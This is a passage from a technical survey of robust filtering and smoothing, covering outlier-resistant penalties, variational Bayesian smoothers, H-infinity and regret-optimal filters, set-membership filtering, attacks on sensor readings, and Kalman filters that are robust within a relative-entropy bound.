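| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10%, variance 100 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20%, variance 100 | 2.9 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 50%, variance 100 | 7.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
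| 50%, uniform from −10 to 10 | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both robust penalties lose almost no accuracy on clean data, and the Student-t penalty outperforms the other only when outliers are common. On a nonlinear oscillator, the two performed similarly with up to 40% outliers, and the Student-t smoother was better at 70%. These outliers are independent and centred on the truth, so they partly cancel out. An adversary who corrupted half the readings could do much more damage by making them agree on a different curve.

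An outlier-resistant penalty works better than giving the squared-penalty smoother a larger noise variance. In the survey's simulation of an electric motor, 10% of the angle readings had errors with 100 times the usual standard deviation. Given the true overall variance of 10.009 instead of the nominal 0.01, the squared-penalty smoother gave every reading little weight and flattened the signal. The absolute-penalty smoother, using the nominal variance, followed the true angle closely. Known limits on the state also help. In another example, restricting the trajectory to its known range greatly improved even the squared-penalty smoother, and combining the range with Huber's penalty gave the best result.

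### Heavy-tailed noise and variational inference

The optimisation returns a single path. To get a distribution over paths, Bayesian smoothers treat the unknown precision of each reading as another hidden variable. The exact posterior is then intractable, so variational Bayesian methods approximate it with a product of simpler distributions, one for the states and others for the noise variables.

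Majal and Chughtai (2026), in *Outlier-Robust Variational Bayesian Smoothing with Decoupled Hierarchical Likelihoods*, handle several sensors whose ordinary noise variances are also unknown. In their model each reading is either ordinary, with its sensor's variance $s$, or an outlier with its own precision. The algorithm runs a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother in which each reading's precision is an average of its ordinary and outlier precisions, weighted by the current probability $\Omega$ that the reading is ordinary. It computes each reading's expected squared residual $D$ from the smoothed states, then updates $\Omega$, the outlier precisions and $s$, and repeats until the smoothed states converge.

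The estimate of $s$ is roughly an average of the values of $D$ weighted by $\Omega$. As $D$ grows, the likelihood of the ordinary case falls like $e^{-D/2s}$, while that of the outlier case falls only like a power of $D$. $\Omega D$ therefore goes to zero, so an extreme outlier has no direct effect on the estimated variance. Majal and Chughtai prove this for a single update with the other estimated quantities held fixed, which does not bound the error of the final path.

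They tested the smoother on tracking a target with five distance sensors and five bearing sensors. The table gives the normalised error in the state, averaged over 30 trials, when the outliers are all positive and have ten times the usual standard deviation. The reference smoother uses the true contamination statistics.

| Share of outliers | Reference | Majal and Chughtai | Huber-based | Gaussian–gamma mixture | Ordinary |
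|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.148 | 44.7 |
| 60% | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.121 | 0.131 | 35.7 |

At 60% the error is nearly twice the reference. With zero-mean outliers of the same size, the error is only about 9% above the reference, which suggests that much of the increase comes from the outliers being one-sided. The method also works poorly when the initial guess for a sensor's noise is far too high.

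One-sided errors are common in positioning because reflected signals travel further and make distances look too long. *Robust Inference for State-Space Models with Skewed Measurement Noise* (2015) therefore builds a variational filter and smoother on a skewed version of the Student-t distribution, under which large errors fall mostly in one direction.

### Outliers and jumps

A robust penalty on the readings makes jumps in the state harder to follow, as clipping does in a filter. Suppose the random walk jumps from 0 to 100 and stays there. With squared penalties on both readings and steps, the smoothed estimate is off by 28 at the first reading after the jump. With absolute penalties on readings and squared penalties on steps, it is off by 45, and the estimate climbs over about 20 steps, half of them before the jump.

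Putting an absolute or Student-t penalty on the steps as well lets the trajectory make a few large moves. If both penalties are absolute and equally weighted, a path that stays at 0 pays 100 for each reading of 100, and a path that follows the readings pays 100 for each jump up or down:

| Readings after a run of zeros | Cost of staying at 0 | Cost of following |
|---|---|---|
| 100, end of sequence | 100 | 100 |
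| 100, 0, 0, … | 100 | 200 |
| 100, 100, end of sequence | 200 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0, … | 200 | 200 |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, … | 300 | 200 |

The top row shows the case a filter faces, with no evidence to tell a bad reading from a jump, as Ruckdeschel and colleagues note. One more reading is enough to tell them apart. In a probability model where 1% of steps and 1% of readings have variance 10,000 instead of 1, the two are equally probable after a single reading of 100. If the next reading is close to 0, a bad reading becomes more than 4,000 times as probable as a jump, and if it is close to 100, the ratio is reversed.

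Smoothing has this advantage only when relevant later readings exist. The last reading in a sequence has none, and a change in velocity may take many position readings to show. The last two rows of the table show that consecutive false readings that agree can also defeat smoothing. Two are ambiguous, and three look like a real, temporary change in the state.

The survey's motor example also has jumps, which are rare impulses of torque on the shaft. The best linear smoother badly underestimated the largest impulse. A smoother that penalized the absolute value of the disturbances recovered the impulses well and was clearly more accurate over 200 simulated runs.

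### Minimax smoothing

The smoothers above assume a shape for the noise, whereas minimax smoothers assume only a class of models. *Performance Bounds in Robust Filtering and Smoothing* (Papantoni-Kazakos, 1982) considers a signal observed in known noise. The signal is known only to belong to a convex, closed class of stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. The estimator applies a fixed function to short blocks of readings, then combines the results linearly over the past and the future. The paper proves that the minimax problem has a saddle point, meaning that the class contains a least favourable process whose best estimator does no worse on any other member. The designer can therefore find the least favourable process by computing the smallest achievable error for each process and picking the one for which it is largest.

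If the fixed function leaves the readings unchanged, the estimator is linear and its smallest error is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] - \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \frac{|S_{xy}(\omega)|^2}{S_y(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where $S_y$ is the spectrum of the readings, which describes how their variance is spread over frequencies, and $S_{xy}$ is the cross-spectrum of state and readings. Only spectra enter, so the class can be a class of spectra. Papantoni-Kazakos warns that linear smoothers of this kind may be highly non-robust, because a small change in the probability law can change the spectrum enormously. If 1% of the random walk's readings acquire an extra error with standard deviation 100, the noise variance rises from 1 to 101. A linear smoother designed for that case must distrust every reading, as in the motor example. Applying a suitable nonlinear function to the readings first can avoid this.

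More recent work allows for uncertainty in the state-space model. *Robust fixed-lag smoothing under model perturbations* (Yi and Zorzi, 2022) estimates the state a fixed number of steps in the past. The model's transition and reading probabilities may differ from the nominal ones at each step, within a limit on their Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the smoother is designed for the least favourable case. That least favourable model is Gaussian, and the smoother is a Kalman recursion with an enlarged covariance. Because the smoother is still linear in the readings, a single gross error can shift the estimate without limit.

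In a tracking simulation with a lag of 20 steps, the robust smoother's position errors were 0.29 in both directions, compared with 0.41 and 0.33 for the standard smoother. With a limit five times as large, they were 0.50 and 0.48, compared with 0.61 in both directions. Each comparison uses one trajectory of about 500 steps drawn from the least favourable model, so it measures the benefit in the worst case but gives little indication of how much accuracy the robust smoother loses when the nominal model is right.

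In *Robust Smoothing for Estimating Optical Phase Varying as a Continuous Resonant Process*, Roy, Rehman and colleagues estimate the phase of a light beam disturbed by a device whose resonant frequency is uncertain. Their constraint limits the total squared disturbance over the interval to a constant plus an amount that depends on the path of the state. The states compatible with the constraint and the readings form an ellipsoid, and the estimate is its centre. They find the ellipsoid by solving one equation forwards in time and another backwards. Their smoother had a lower worst-case error than the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother and a robust filter for the same system. They left out uncertainty in the device's damping because the robust smoother offered little improvement in that case.

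## Guarantees against bounded disturbances

Minimax smoothers protect against a class of probability models. A filter can instead carry a guarantee that covers the particular disturbances $w_t$ and $v_t$ in one sequence, with no assumption about where their values come from. The best-known filter of this kind is the H-infinity filter, named after the symbol for a system's largest amplification over all frequencies. *From Here to Infinity* (Simon, 2001) traces it to mathematics George Zames developed in 1981 and a filter Mike Grimble introduced in 1987.

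### The H-infinity filter

The designer chooses a number $\gamma$ and requires that, whatever the starting state and the disturbances,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - m_t\|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2\Bigl[(x_0-m_0)^\top P_0^{-1}(x_0-m_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^\top Q^{-1} w_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^\top R^{-1} v_t\Bigr].$$

The left side is the total squared estimation error. The bracket on the right is the total energy of the disturbances, including the error in the initial guess. $Q$ and $R$ are weights that set how much each kind of disturbance counts toward this total, rather than noise covariances. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about a version for nonlinear systems, and adds that the matrix $P$ becomes an upper bound on the error covariance.

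Hassibi, Kailath and Sayed (2000), in *Array Algorithms for Estimation*, give the solution. When the aim is to estimate the whole state, the update step, including the formula for the gain $K_t$, is the Kalman filter's. Only the recursion for $P_t^-$ changes:

$$P_{t+1}^- = F\Bigl[(P_t^-)^{-1} + H^\top R^{-1} H - \gamma^{-2} I\Bigr]^{-1} F^\top + Q.$$

Without the term $\gamma^{-2} I$, this is the Kalman recursion, so the Kalman filter is the limit as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. An inverse covariance measures information, and the term subtracts some of it at every step.

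The bracket must stay positive definite or, equivalently, every eigenvalue of $(I-K_tH)P_t^-$ must be smaller than $\gamma^2$ at every step. If this fails, no filter that uses only past and present readings can meet the requirement over that length of sequence. There is generally no formula for the smallest possible $\gamma$, so designers find it by bisection.

The guarantee is that the disturbance energy minus $\gamma^{-2}$ times the total squared error is never negative for any disturbance sequence. This difference is a quadratic function of the disturbances, so the proof completes the square, and the existence condition keeps the squares' coefficients positive. The proof takes no averages, so the guarantee needs no probability model. The noise can have a nonzero mean, depend on the state, or come from an opponent who knows the filter's equations. *Game Theory Approach to Discrete Filter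 Design* (Shen and Deng, 1997) derives the filter from a two-person game in which the designer chooses the estimates and the opponent chooses the disturbances.

### The price in the random-walk example

For the random walk, the steady-state value of $P^-$ is

$$P^- = \frac12\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{4\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}}\right).$$

With $\gamma^2 = 2$ this gives $P^- = 2$, and the gain rises from 0.618 to 0.667. With $\gamma^2 = 1$, $P_t^-$ has no steady value because it grows by 1 at each step. The gains are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1, and a filter with a gain of 1 would copy the latest reading. With $\gamma^2 = 0.9$ the existence condition fails at the fifth reading.

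The table gives the long-run behaviour of each design. The average error is calculated assuming that the nominal model is right, and the worst-case ratio is the largest possible ratio of error energy to disturbance energy.

| Design | Gain | Average squared error | Worst-case ratio | Shift from a reading wrong by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.38 | 61.8 |
| $\gamma^2 = 2$ | 0.667 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 66.7 |
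| $\gamma^2 = 1.2$ | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.11 | 75.0 |
| $\gamma^2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The Kalman filter, with a ratio of 1.38, already meets the requirement for $\gamma^2 = 2$. *H∞ bounds for least-squares estimators* (Hassibi and Kailath, 2001) proves that the Kalman filter's estimate of the current state never amplifies disturbance energy more than fourfold, while an H-infinity-optimal filter does not amplify it at all. The Kalman filter's worst-case ratio can be higher for predictions of the next state, and in the random walk it is 3.62.

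The gain rises because the most damaging disturbance for the Kalman filter is a steady drift partly masked by errors in the readings. Suppose the state climbs by 0.618 at every step while every reading is 1 too low. The estimate settles 1.38 below the state, so each step adds 1.91 to the squared error and only 1.38 to the disturbance energy. A filter that copies its readings cannot fall behind in this way, because its error is the error in the latest reading, which is already included in the right side of the guarantee.

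For the same reason, the filter offers little protection against a single huge outlier. One reading wrong by 100 has an energy of 10,000, so the guarantee with $\gamma^2 = 2$ only limits the total squared error to 20,000. The filter's actual total is 5,000, which is within the guarantee but worse than the Kalman filter's total of about 4,470. *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers* (2019) nevertheless lists H-infinity filtering among the methods for outliers, because it treats them as unknown but bounded. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* that assuming bounded disturbances is often unreasonable, and that outliers require a nonlinear filter.

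In Simon's simulation of a vehicle with a speed sensor, the H-infinity filter had smaller errors than the Kalman filter in both speed and position. The Kalman filter's design assumed sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2 feet per second, but the actual noise was uniform between −1 and 1, and the random accelerations were twice as large as assumed. Both mistakes made the Kalman filter's gain too low, while the H-infinity design errs towards a high gain. A sensor noisier than expected would probably have reversed the result. Simon concedes that the Kalman filter generally performs better, and that the H-infinity filter is harder to tune because the designer must choose $\gamma$ and four matrices.

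Shen and Deng estimated the position of a damped oscillator from readings of its velocity. When they varied the oscillator's frequency and damping from their design values, the H-infinity filter's error spectrum had lower peaks than the Kalman filter's, which supports the claim that the H-infinity filter also tolerates errors in the model. They report that it gave better estimates than the Kalman filter even when the noise statistics were known, but that result comes from a simulated run, and the advantage cannot hold on average.

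Many filters satisfy the guarantee for a given $\gamma$, and the recursion above is the simplest. *On nonlinear filters for mixed H^2/H^∞ estimation* (1997) finds the one with the smallest average error for Gaussian disturbances and a finite sequence. This filter is nonlinear and carries $2n+1$ numbers from step to step for a state with $n$ components.

### Risk-sensitive filtering

The same recursion also follows from a probability model with an unusual cost. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with covariances $Q$ and $R$, and the designer minimises

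$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\sum_{i\le t}\|x_i - m_i\|^2\right)\right]$$

instead of the expected squared error. Large errors then dominate the cost. With $\gamma^2 = 2$, an error of 1 multiplies the cost by 1.28 and an error of 4 multiplies it by 55.

The Gaussian density of the disturbances is proportional to $e^{-E/2}$, where $E$ is their energy. The expectation is therefore an integral of

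$$\exp\left(-\frac12\Bigl[E - \gamma^{-2}\sum_i\|x_i-m_i\|^2\Bigr]\right),$$

and the bracket is the quantity that the H-infinity guarantee keeps from becoming negative. If it can fall without limit in some direction, the integral diverges, and the cost is infinite. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996), in *Linear estimation in Krein spaces. Part II. Applications*, treat the two kinds of filter as special cases of one theory. A designer who believes the Gaussian model but dreads large errors, and one who believes no model at all, can end up with the same gain of 0.667.

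*Risk Sensitive Filtering for Singular Systems subject to Round-Robin Protocol* (2026) gives past errors and the current error separate weights in the exponent. If the weight on past errors is zero, the result is the Kalman filter, because the posterior is Gaussian and its mean minimises any cost that grows with the size of the error. Weighting past errors emphasises the histories in which earlier estimates were far off, so the filter behaves as though its prediction were less reliable, and the gain rises.

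An exponential cost can be applied to any probability model, including one with discrete states, where disturbance energy has no obvious meaning. *Filtering problems with exponential criteria for general Gaussian signals* (2009) cites a 1995 paper on risk-sensitive filtering and smoothing for hidden Markov models.

### Regret against a filter that sees the future

The trade-off between average and worst-case error arises only because a filter cannot wait. Sabag and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-Optimal Filtering for Prediction and Estimation*, start from the fact that, among estimators that use the whole sequence, the ordinary smoother is best in both senses. In the random walk its average squared error is 0.447 and its worst-case ratio is 1. They take it as the benchmark and define the regret of a filter as

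$$\max_{w,v}\; \frac{\Bigl|\sum_t \|x_t - m_t\|^2 - \sum_t \|x_t - m_t^s\|^2\Bigr|}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2 + \sum_t \|v_t\|^2},$$

where $m_t^s$ is the smoothed estimate and both estimators face the same disturbances. The regret-optimal filter makes this as small as possible. An H-infinity filter guards against disturbances that would hurt any estimator, whereas regret counts only the part of the damage that the smoother would have avoided.

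To find the filter, Sabag and Hassibi reduce the task to the Nehari problem, the classical problem of approximating an operation that depends on future inputs as closely as possible with one that uses only past inputs. A test on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix shows whether a given level of regret is achievable, and bisection finds the lowest such level. Their filter has three times as many internal variables as the model. The version that predicts the next state is the sum of a Kalman filter and a correction term. In *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, Goel and Hassibi (2021) allow the model's matrices to change over time. They build a larger linear system whose H-infinity filter is the regret-optimal filter for the original system.

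Sabag and Hassibi compare the designs on a scalar state that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step:

| Estimator | Average squared error | Worst-case ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Kalman | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| H-infinity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Regret-optimal | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.38 |

The regret-optimal filter's average error is 8% higher than the Kalman filter's, but its worst-case ratio exceeds the smallest achievable one by less than half as much. The compromise is less favourable when predicting the next position of a moving object. There, the regret-optimal filter has an average error of 3.82 and a worst-case ratio of 4.00, close to the H-infinity filter's 3.86 and 3.89, while the Kalman filter has 3.33 and 6.04. In simulations of estimating the current position, the regret-optimal filter performed between the other two under purely random and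 purely adversarial disturbances, and did better than both when the two kinds were added together.

In the random walk, the Kalman filter has a regret of 0.84, and copying the readings has a regret of 0.97. The smallest regret for a filter with a constant gain is 0.54, at a gain of 0.73. This gain is again higher than the Kalman filter's 0.618, and the filter is again linear, so a gross error in one reading distorts its estimate more than it distorts the Kalman filter's.

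### Set-membership filtering

Set-membership filters, which date from the 1960s, limit each disturbance instead of the total energy of all disturbances. They assume only that every noise term lies in a known set, and they return the region of states compatible with the readings so far instead of a single estimate.

Suppose a random walk starts at 0 and moves by at most 1 at each step, and each reading is off by at most 1. After one step the state must lie in $[-1, 1]$. If the first reading is 1.4, the state must also lie in $[0.4, 2.4]$, so the region of possible states is the overlap, $[0.4, 1]$. The next step widens it to $[-0.6, 2]$, and the next reading can narrow it again. If the noise bounds hold, the state is certain to be in the region, even if an adversary chose the noise. When the state has several components, the exact region soon becomes complicated, so most filters of this kind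 enclose it in a simpler shape such as an ellipsoid.

Cong, Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Rethinking the Mathematical Framework and Optimality of Set-Membership Filtering*, show that alternately widening and cutting the region gives the smallest possible region only under a condition analogous to the Markov assumption. Otherwise the region is still guaranteed to contain the state, but it may be larger than necessary. For example, if the sensor has the same unknown offset at every step, the differences between readings give the state's movements exactly, but the standard recursion does not use this information.

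The guarantee no longer holds once a single noise term exceeds its bound, and small violations are more dangerous than large ones because they can go undetected. If the first reading is 100, the interval $[99, 101]$ does not overlap $[-1, 1]$, so the region is empty and the designer knows that some assumption is false, though not which one. Suppose instead that the true state is 0.6 and the correct reading, 1.4, arrives as 2.0. Then $[1, 3]$ and $[-1, 1]$ overlap only at 1, so the filter excludes the true state and reports no uncertainty. A wrong starting region can also make the filter exclude the true state, and *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters With Respect to Initial Conditions* (2022) studies how these filters depend on that region.

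Gaussian noise has no bound, so the designer must choose one. Wider bounds are violated less often but make the answer less informative. With limits of three standard deviations on both kinds of noise, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is about 42%. The region after a reading can then be up to 6 wide, compared with 3.1 for the Kalman filter's 95% interval.

Set-membership filtering also applies to discrete chains, where the region becomes the set of states allowed by the transitions and consistent with the readings. It is useful only if some readings are impossible in some states. In the valve example, a sensor that is sometimes wrong can give either report in either position, so the set always contains both positions.

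### Small attacks on the readings alone

The H-infinity guarantee covers disturbances to the state and to the readings together. Many attackers can reach only the readings. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, keep the Gaussian noise of the nominal model and add a perturbation $\delta$ to the stacked readings $Y$. The opponent sees the state and all the noise before choosing $\delta$, whose total energy may not exceed $\varepsilon^2$. The estimate is a linear function $LY$ of the readings, and the designer solves

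$$\min_L\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \|x_k - L(Y+\delta)\|^2\Bigr].$$

The maximisation is not a convex problem, but Zhang and colleagues solve it exactly. They compute the singular value decomposition of $L$ once, and then solve an equation in one unknown for each simulated sequence. The outer problem is convex in $L$, so stochastic gradient descent on simulated sequences converges to the best estimator. They also minimise weighted sums of the error without an attack and the error with one, and varying the weights traces the whole curve of best trade-offs.

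For a scalar state the worst attack has a simple form. If the ordinary error is $b$, the opponent pushes the estimate further in the same direction, and the error becomes $|b| + \varepsilon\|L\|$, where $\|L\|$ is the root of the sum of the squared weights on the readings. The formula gives these figures for a constant-gain filter in the random walk when $\varepsilon = 1$:

| Gain | Squared error without attack | Squared error with attack |
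|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.74 |
| 0.618 (Kalman) | 0.62 | 1.90 |
| 0.667 (H-infinity, $\gamma^2=2$) | 0.63 | 2.02 |
| 1 (H-infinity, $\gamma^2=1$) | 1.00 | 3.60 |

The best constant gain is now 0.47, lower than the Kalman filter's. Since the opponent cannot move the state, the filter can safely rely on its predictions, and a smaller gain spreads the weight over more readings. Robustness to bounded disturbances can therefore require a higher or a lower gain, depending on which disturbances the filter is designed for.

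How steep the trade-off is depends on observability. The usual test gives only a yes or no, so Zhang and colleagues use a graded measure, the observability Gramian

$$W = \sum_{t=0}^{N} (F^t)^\top H^\top H F^t.$$

For a starting state $x$ and no noise, $x^\top W x$ is the total energy of the readings. If $W$ has a small eigenvalue, some large differences in the state barely change the readings, so the estimator has to amplify small differences in the readings, and it amplifies the perturbation too. Zhang and colleagues bound the extra error that an attack causes in the Kalman estimator. Their lower bound grows as the Gramian becomes small overall, and their upper bound shrinks as its smallest eigenvalue grows. More sensor noise can reduce the upper bound, because the Kalman filter then puts less weight on the readings.

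The experiments agree with the bounds. In a rotating two-component system where the sensor reads one component, slower rotation lowered the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian from 1.22 to 0.58. Both errors rose, and the tradeoff curve between them grew longer. A second test involved estimating an object's starting position and velocity from position readings. The robust estimator's error under attack was far below the Kalman smoother's when the velocity was hard to infer, and the advantage shrank as the velocity became easier to infer. A small neural network did no better than the best linear estimator, and its error under attack may have been higher than measured because the search for the worst perturbation was only approximate for the network.

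The last experiment compared four filters on a two-component system. Without an attack, the Kalman filter was best. When an attack added a sine wave to the sensor's readings, the robust filter was much better than the Kalman and H-infinity filters, and slightly better than a mixed design that Zhang and colleagues had tuned for this setting. The H-infinity filter did poorly in both cases. The robust filter did well even though its guarantee didn't cover this attack. Its design allowed a perturbation energy of 0.56 over ten readings, and the sine wave's energy was 5.

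When the adversary disturbs the state as well as the observations, the problem becomes closer to H-infinity filtering. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case over an infinite horizon, with an adversary who knows the past noise but not the future noise. Its bounds for state estimation are similar, and the Gramian again determines how much accuracy on clean data the designer gives up. When a controller can measure the state directly, the best design is exactly an H-infinity controller, with $\gamma$ determined by the noise level and the adversary's budget.

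## Worst case over models close in relative entropy

An H-infinity filter needs no probability model, and a Kalman filter is optimal only if its model is exactly right. Many designers are in between: they think the nominal model is roughly right and can say how far off it might be. One way to measure the gap is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a nominal density $f$ and a true density $\tilde f$ it is

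$$D(\tilde f, f) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde f}\left[\ln \frac{\tilde f}{f}\right],$$

the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which data from the true model favour that model over the nominal one. It is zero only if the two models agree. For a single Gaussian noise term with nominal variance 1, shifting the mean by $\delta$ costs $\delta^2/2$, and changing the variance to $k$ costs $\tfrac12(k-1-\ln k)$. A relative entropy of 0.0088 therefore allows a shift of 0.13 or a variance of 1.2.

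### The game and its solution

Levy and Nikoukhah (2010), in *Robust State Space Filtering under Incremental Model Perturbations*, set up a game between the designer and an opponent, "nature". At each step, the nominal model gives a joint distribution for the current reading and the next state. Nature may replace it with any distribution within relative entropy $c$, and the designer chooses the estimate $g$ of the next state that solves

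$$\min_{g}\ \max_{D(\tilde f_t, f_t)\le c}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde f_t}\bigl[\|x_{t+1} - g(y_t)\|^2 \,\big|\, y_{1:t-1}\bigr].$$

For a given estimator, nature's best reply is to multiply the nominal density by $\exp\bigl(\tfrac{\theta}{2}\|x_{t+1}-g(y_t)\|^2\bigr)$ and rescale it, with $\theta$ as large as the budget $c$ allows. This moves probability towards outcomes where the estimate is far off. If the nominal density is Gaussian, so is the new one. The extra factor grows equally in every direction from the estimate, so if the estimate is the nominal conditional mean, it is also the conditional mean under nature's model, and the designer has no reason to change it. Only the covariance changes. Its inverse falls by $\theta I$, so the covariance grows.

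The robust estimate for any one step is therefore the ordinary one. The filter differs from the Kalman filter because the larger covariance carries over to the next reading:

$$P_t^- = F P_{t-1}F^\top + Q, \qquad V_t = \bigl[(P_t^-)^{-1} - \theta_t I\bigr]^{-1},$$

$$K_t = V_t H^\top (H V_t H^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad P_t = (I - K_t H)V_t.$$

The budget determines $\theta_t$ through

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\operatorname{tr}\bigl((I-\theta_t P_t^-)^{-1} - I\bigr) + \ln\det(I-\theta_t P_t^-)\Bigr] = c.$$

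The left side rises from zero to infinity as $\theta_t$ goes from zero to the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of $P_t^-$, so every budget determines exactly one $\theta_t$. This would be a risk-sensitive filter if $\theta_t$ were constant, but here $\theta_t$ changes with the covariance.

In the random-walk example, $\theta = 0.1$ gives a steady predicted variance of $5/3$. The worst-case model increases this to $1/(0.6-0.1) = 2$, so the gain is $2/3$. The update reduces the variance to $2/3$, and the prediction step adds $1$, which returns it to $5/3$. The corresponding relative-entropy budget is $\tfrac12(0.2 + \ln\tfrac56) \approx 0.0088$. The H-infinity filter with $\gamma^2 = 2$ has the same gain.

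As with that filter, a gross error in one reading shifts the estimate more than it would in the Kalman filter. The set of models the filter guards against excludes those in which gross errors are frequent. With a relative entropy limit of 0.0088, an error of 100 can occur in at most about one reading in 560,000.

### The least favourable model

To test the filter, Levy and Nikoukhah construct the worst-case model over a whole sequence. They run the filter forwards to get its gains, then run a second recursion backwards, because the worst-case change to the model at one step also changes the probabilities of earlier states. In the resulting model, the means of the process and measurement noise are proportional to the filter's current error. The model's state must include that error as well as the original state, so it has twice as many components as the nominal model's state.

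In the random walk with $\theta = 0.1$, if the prediction is too low by $e$, then under the worst-case model the next step of the state has mean $0.046e$ and the error in the reading has mean $-0.031e$. On average, the state moves further from the estimate, and the reading error makes the gap look smaller. The noise variances also rise, to 1.14 for the state and 1.06 for the reading. Under this model, the error variance of the predictions is 2.063 for the robust filter and 2.072 for the Kalman filter. Under the nominal model, it is 1.625 for the robust filter and 1.618 for the Kalman filter. The robust filter's error variance is thus about 0.4% lower under the worst-case model and 0.4% higher under the nominal model, so the choice of filter hardly matters here.

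It matters far more in Levy and Nikoukhah's own example. The state has two components that evolve almost identically, and the sensor measures only their difference, so the readings give little information about their sum. With a budget of $10^{-4}$, enough to raise one noise variance by about 2%, the Kalman filter's error variance under the least favourable model was about six times the robust filter's (8 decibels higher). On the nominal model, the robust filter's variance was less than 26% (1 decibel) higher than the Kalman filter's. Increasing the budget tenfold raised the worst-case variances about fivefold.

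The game also excludes any model that violates an exact relation in the nominal model, such as a position that changes by exactly the current velocity, because such a model has infinite relative entropy to the nominal one. Levy and Nikoukhah therefore add at least a little noise to every component. *Robust Kalman Filtering Under Model Uncertainty* (2021) extends the filter to models with noise-free relations.

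### Why the budget applies to each step

Earlier work, including that of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, put a single limit on the relative entropy of the whole sequence. The worst case could then concentrate the allowed deviation at the moment when the model was most vulnerable. Levy and Nikoukhah argue that this is too pessimistic, because a modeller usually takes equal care over every time step. *Distributed Kalman Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2019), which adapts the filter to networks of sensors, also supports a separate limit for each step.

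For a Markov model, the relative entropy of the sequence is the sum of the contributions from each step, plus one for the initial state. A limit of 0.0088 per step adds up to 8.8 over 1,000 steps. If the whole 8.8 could go into one reading, the worst-case model could shift that reading's mean by 4.2 standard deviations. With a separate limit for each step, it can never shift the mean of a reading by more than 0.13 standard deviations, however long the sequence, because the unused part of one step's limit does not carry over to another.

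The per-step budget allows small lasting errors, such as a sensor noise variance of 1.2 or a bias of 0.13 at every step. If the sensor had either error, a record of states and readings over 1,000 steps would typically be several thousand times more likely under the true model than under the nominal one. A designer with such a record could therefore rule out some models in the set, but the filter still guards against them.

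Nature also maximises only the error at the current step, even when a smaller error now would allow a larger one later. Its earlier choices stay fixed because Levy and Nikoukhah could not find a practical algorithm for a version in which nature can also distort the distribution inherited from the past.

### Other divergences

Relative entropy is one of several ways to measure the distance between models. Zorzi (2015), in *Robust Kalman Filtering under Model Perturbations*, replaces it with a family of divergences indexed by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The filter has the same form, but the inflation step changes. For a scalar state it is

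$$V = P\,\bigl[1-(1-\tau)\theta P\bigr]^{-1/(1-\tau)} \quad (\tau < 1), \qquad V = P e^{\theta P} \quad (\tau = 1).$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ gives Levy and Nikoukhah's filter. At $\tau = 1$ the inflated variance is finite for any $\theta$, and the divergence becomes infinite if nature changes the mean at all. This restriction makes no difference at a single step, because nature's best choice leaves the mean unchanged.

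The choice of $\tau$ matters only for large budgets. With a budget of 0.0088, the worst case multiplies a scalar variance by 1.20 at $\tau = 0$ and 1.19 at $\tau = 1$. With a budget of 0.5, the factors are 3.15 and 2.72. Zorzi's simulations of an unstable system with two components show the same pattern. His formula omits the factor of one half, so his tolerances are twice the budgets used here. At a tolerance of 0.1, each robust filter did best on its own least favourable model, and both beat the Kalman filter on both models. At 0.005, the robust filters performed alike and about as well as the Kalman filter.

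Zorzi chose this family because the nominal estimator remains optimal for every $\tau$. According to *On the Robustness of the Bayes and Wiener Estimators under Model Uncertainty* (Zorzi, 2015), this may not hold for the alpha and beta divergence families, and when it does not, the minimax estimator has no closed form. The same paper suggests fitting the nominal model to data and setting the tolerance to the divergence between the fitted model and the sample mean and covariance.

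*Convergence analysis of a family of robust Kalman filters* (Zorzi, 2017) proves that the covariance converges to a unique limit if process noise reaches every component of the state, the state is observable and the tolerance is small enough. Under these conditions, several steps of the recursion together bring any two starting covariances closer. The random walk has a steady state for every tolerance, and its gain approaches 1 as the tolerance grows.

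### Uncertainty in the readings alone

Often the dynamics follow well-known physics and the sensor is the weak part. A budget for the whole model then lets nature spend much of it on changing the dynamics. Yi and Zorzi (2025), in *An update-resilient Kalman filtering approach*, place the ball around the emission density only and keep the nominal dynamics. The designer now estimates the current state after seeing the current reading. Their filter is

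$$K_t = P_t^- H^\top(HP_t^-H^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad P_t = (I-K_tH)P_t^-,$$

$$V_t = (P_t^{-1} - \theta_t I)^{-1}, \qquad P_{t+1}^- = F V_t F^\top + Q.$$

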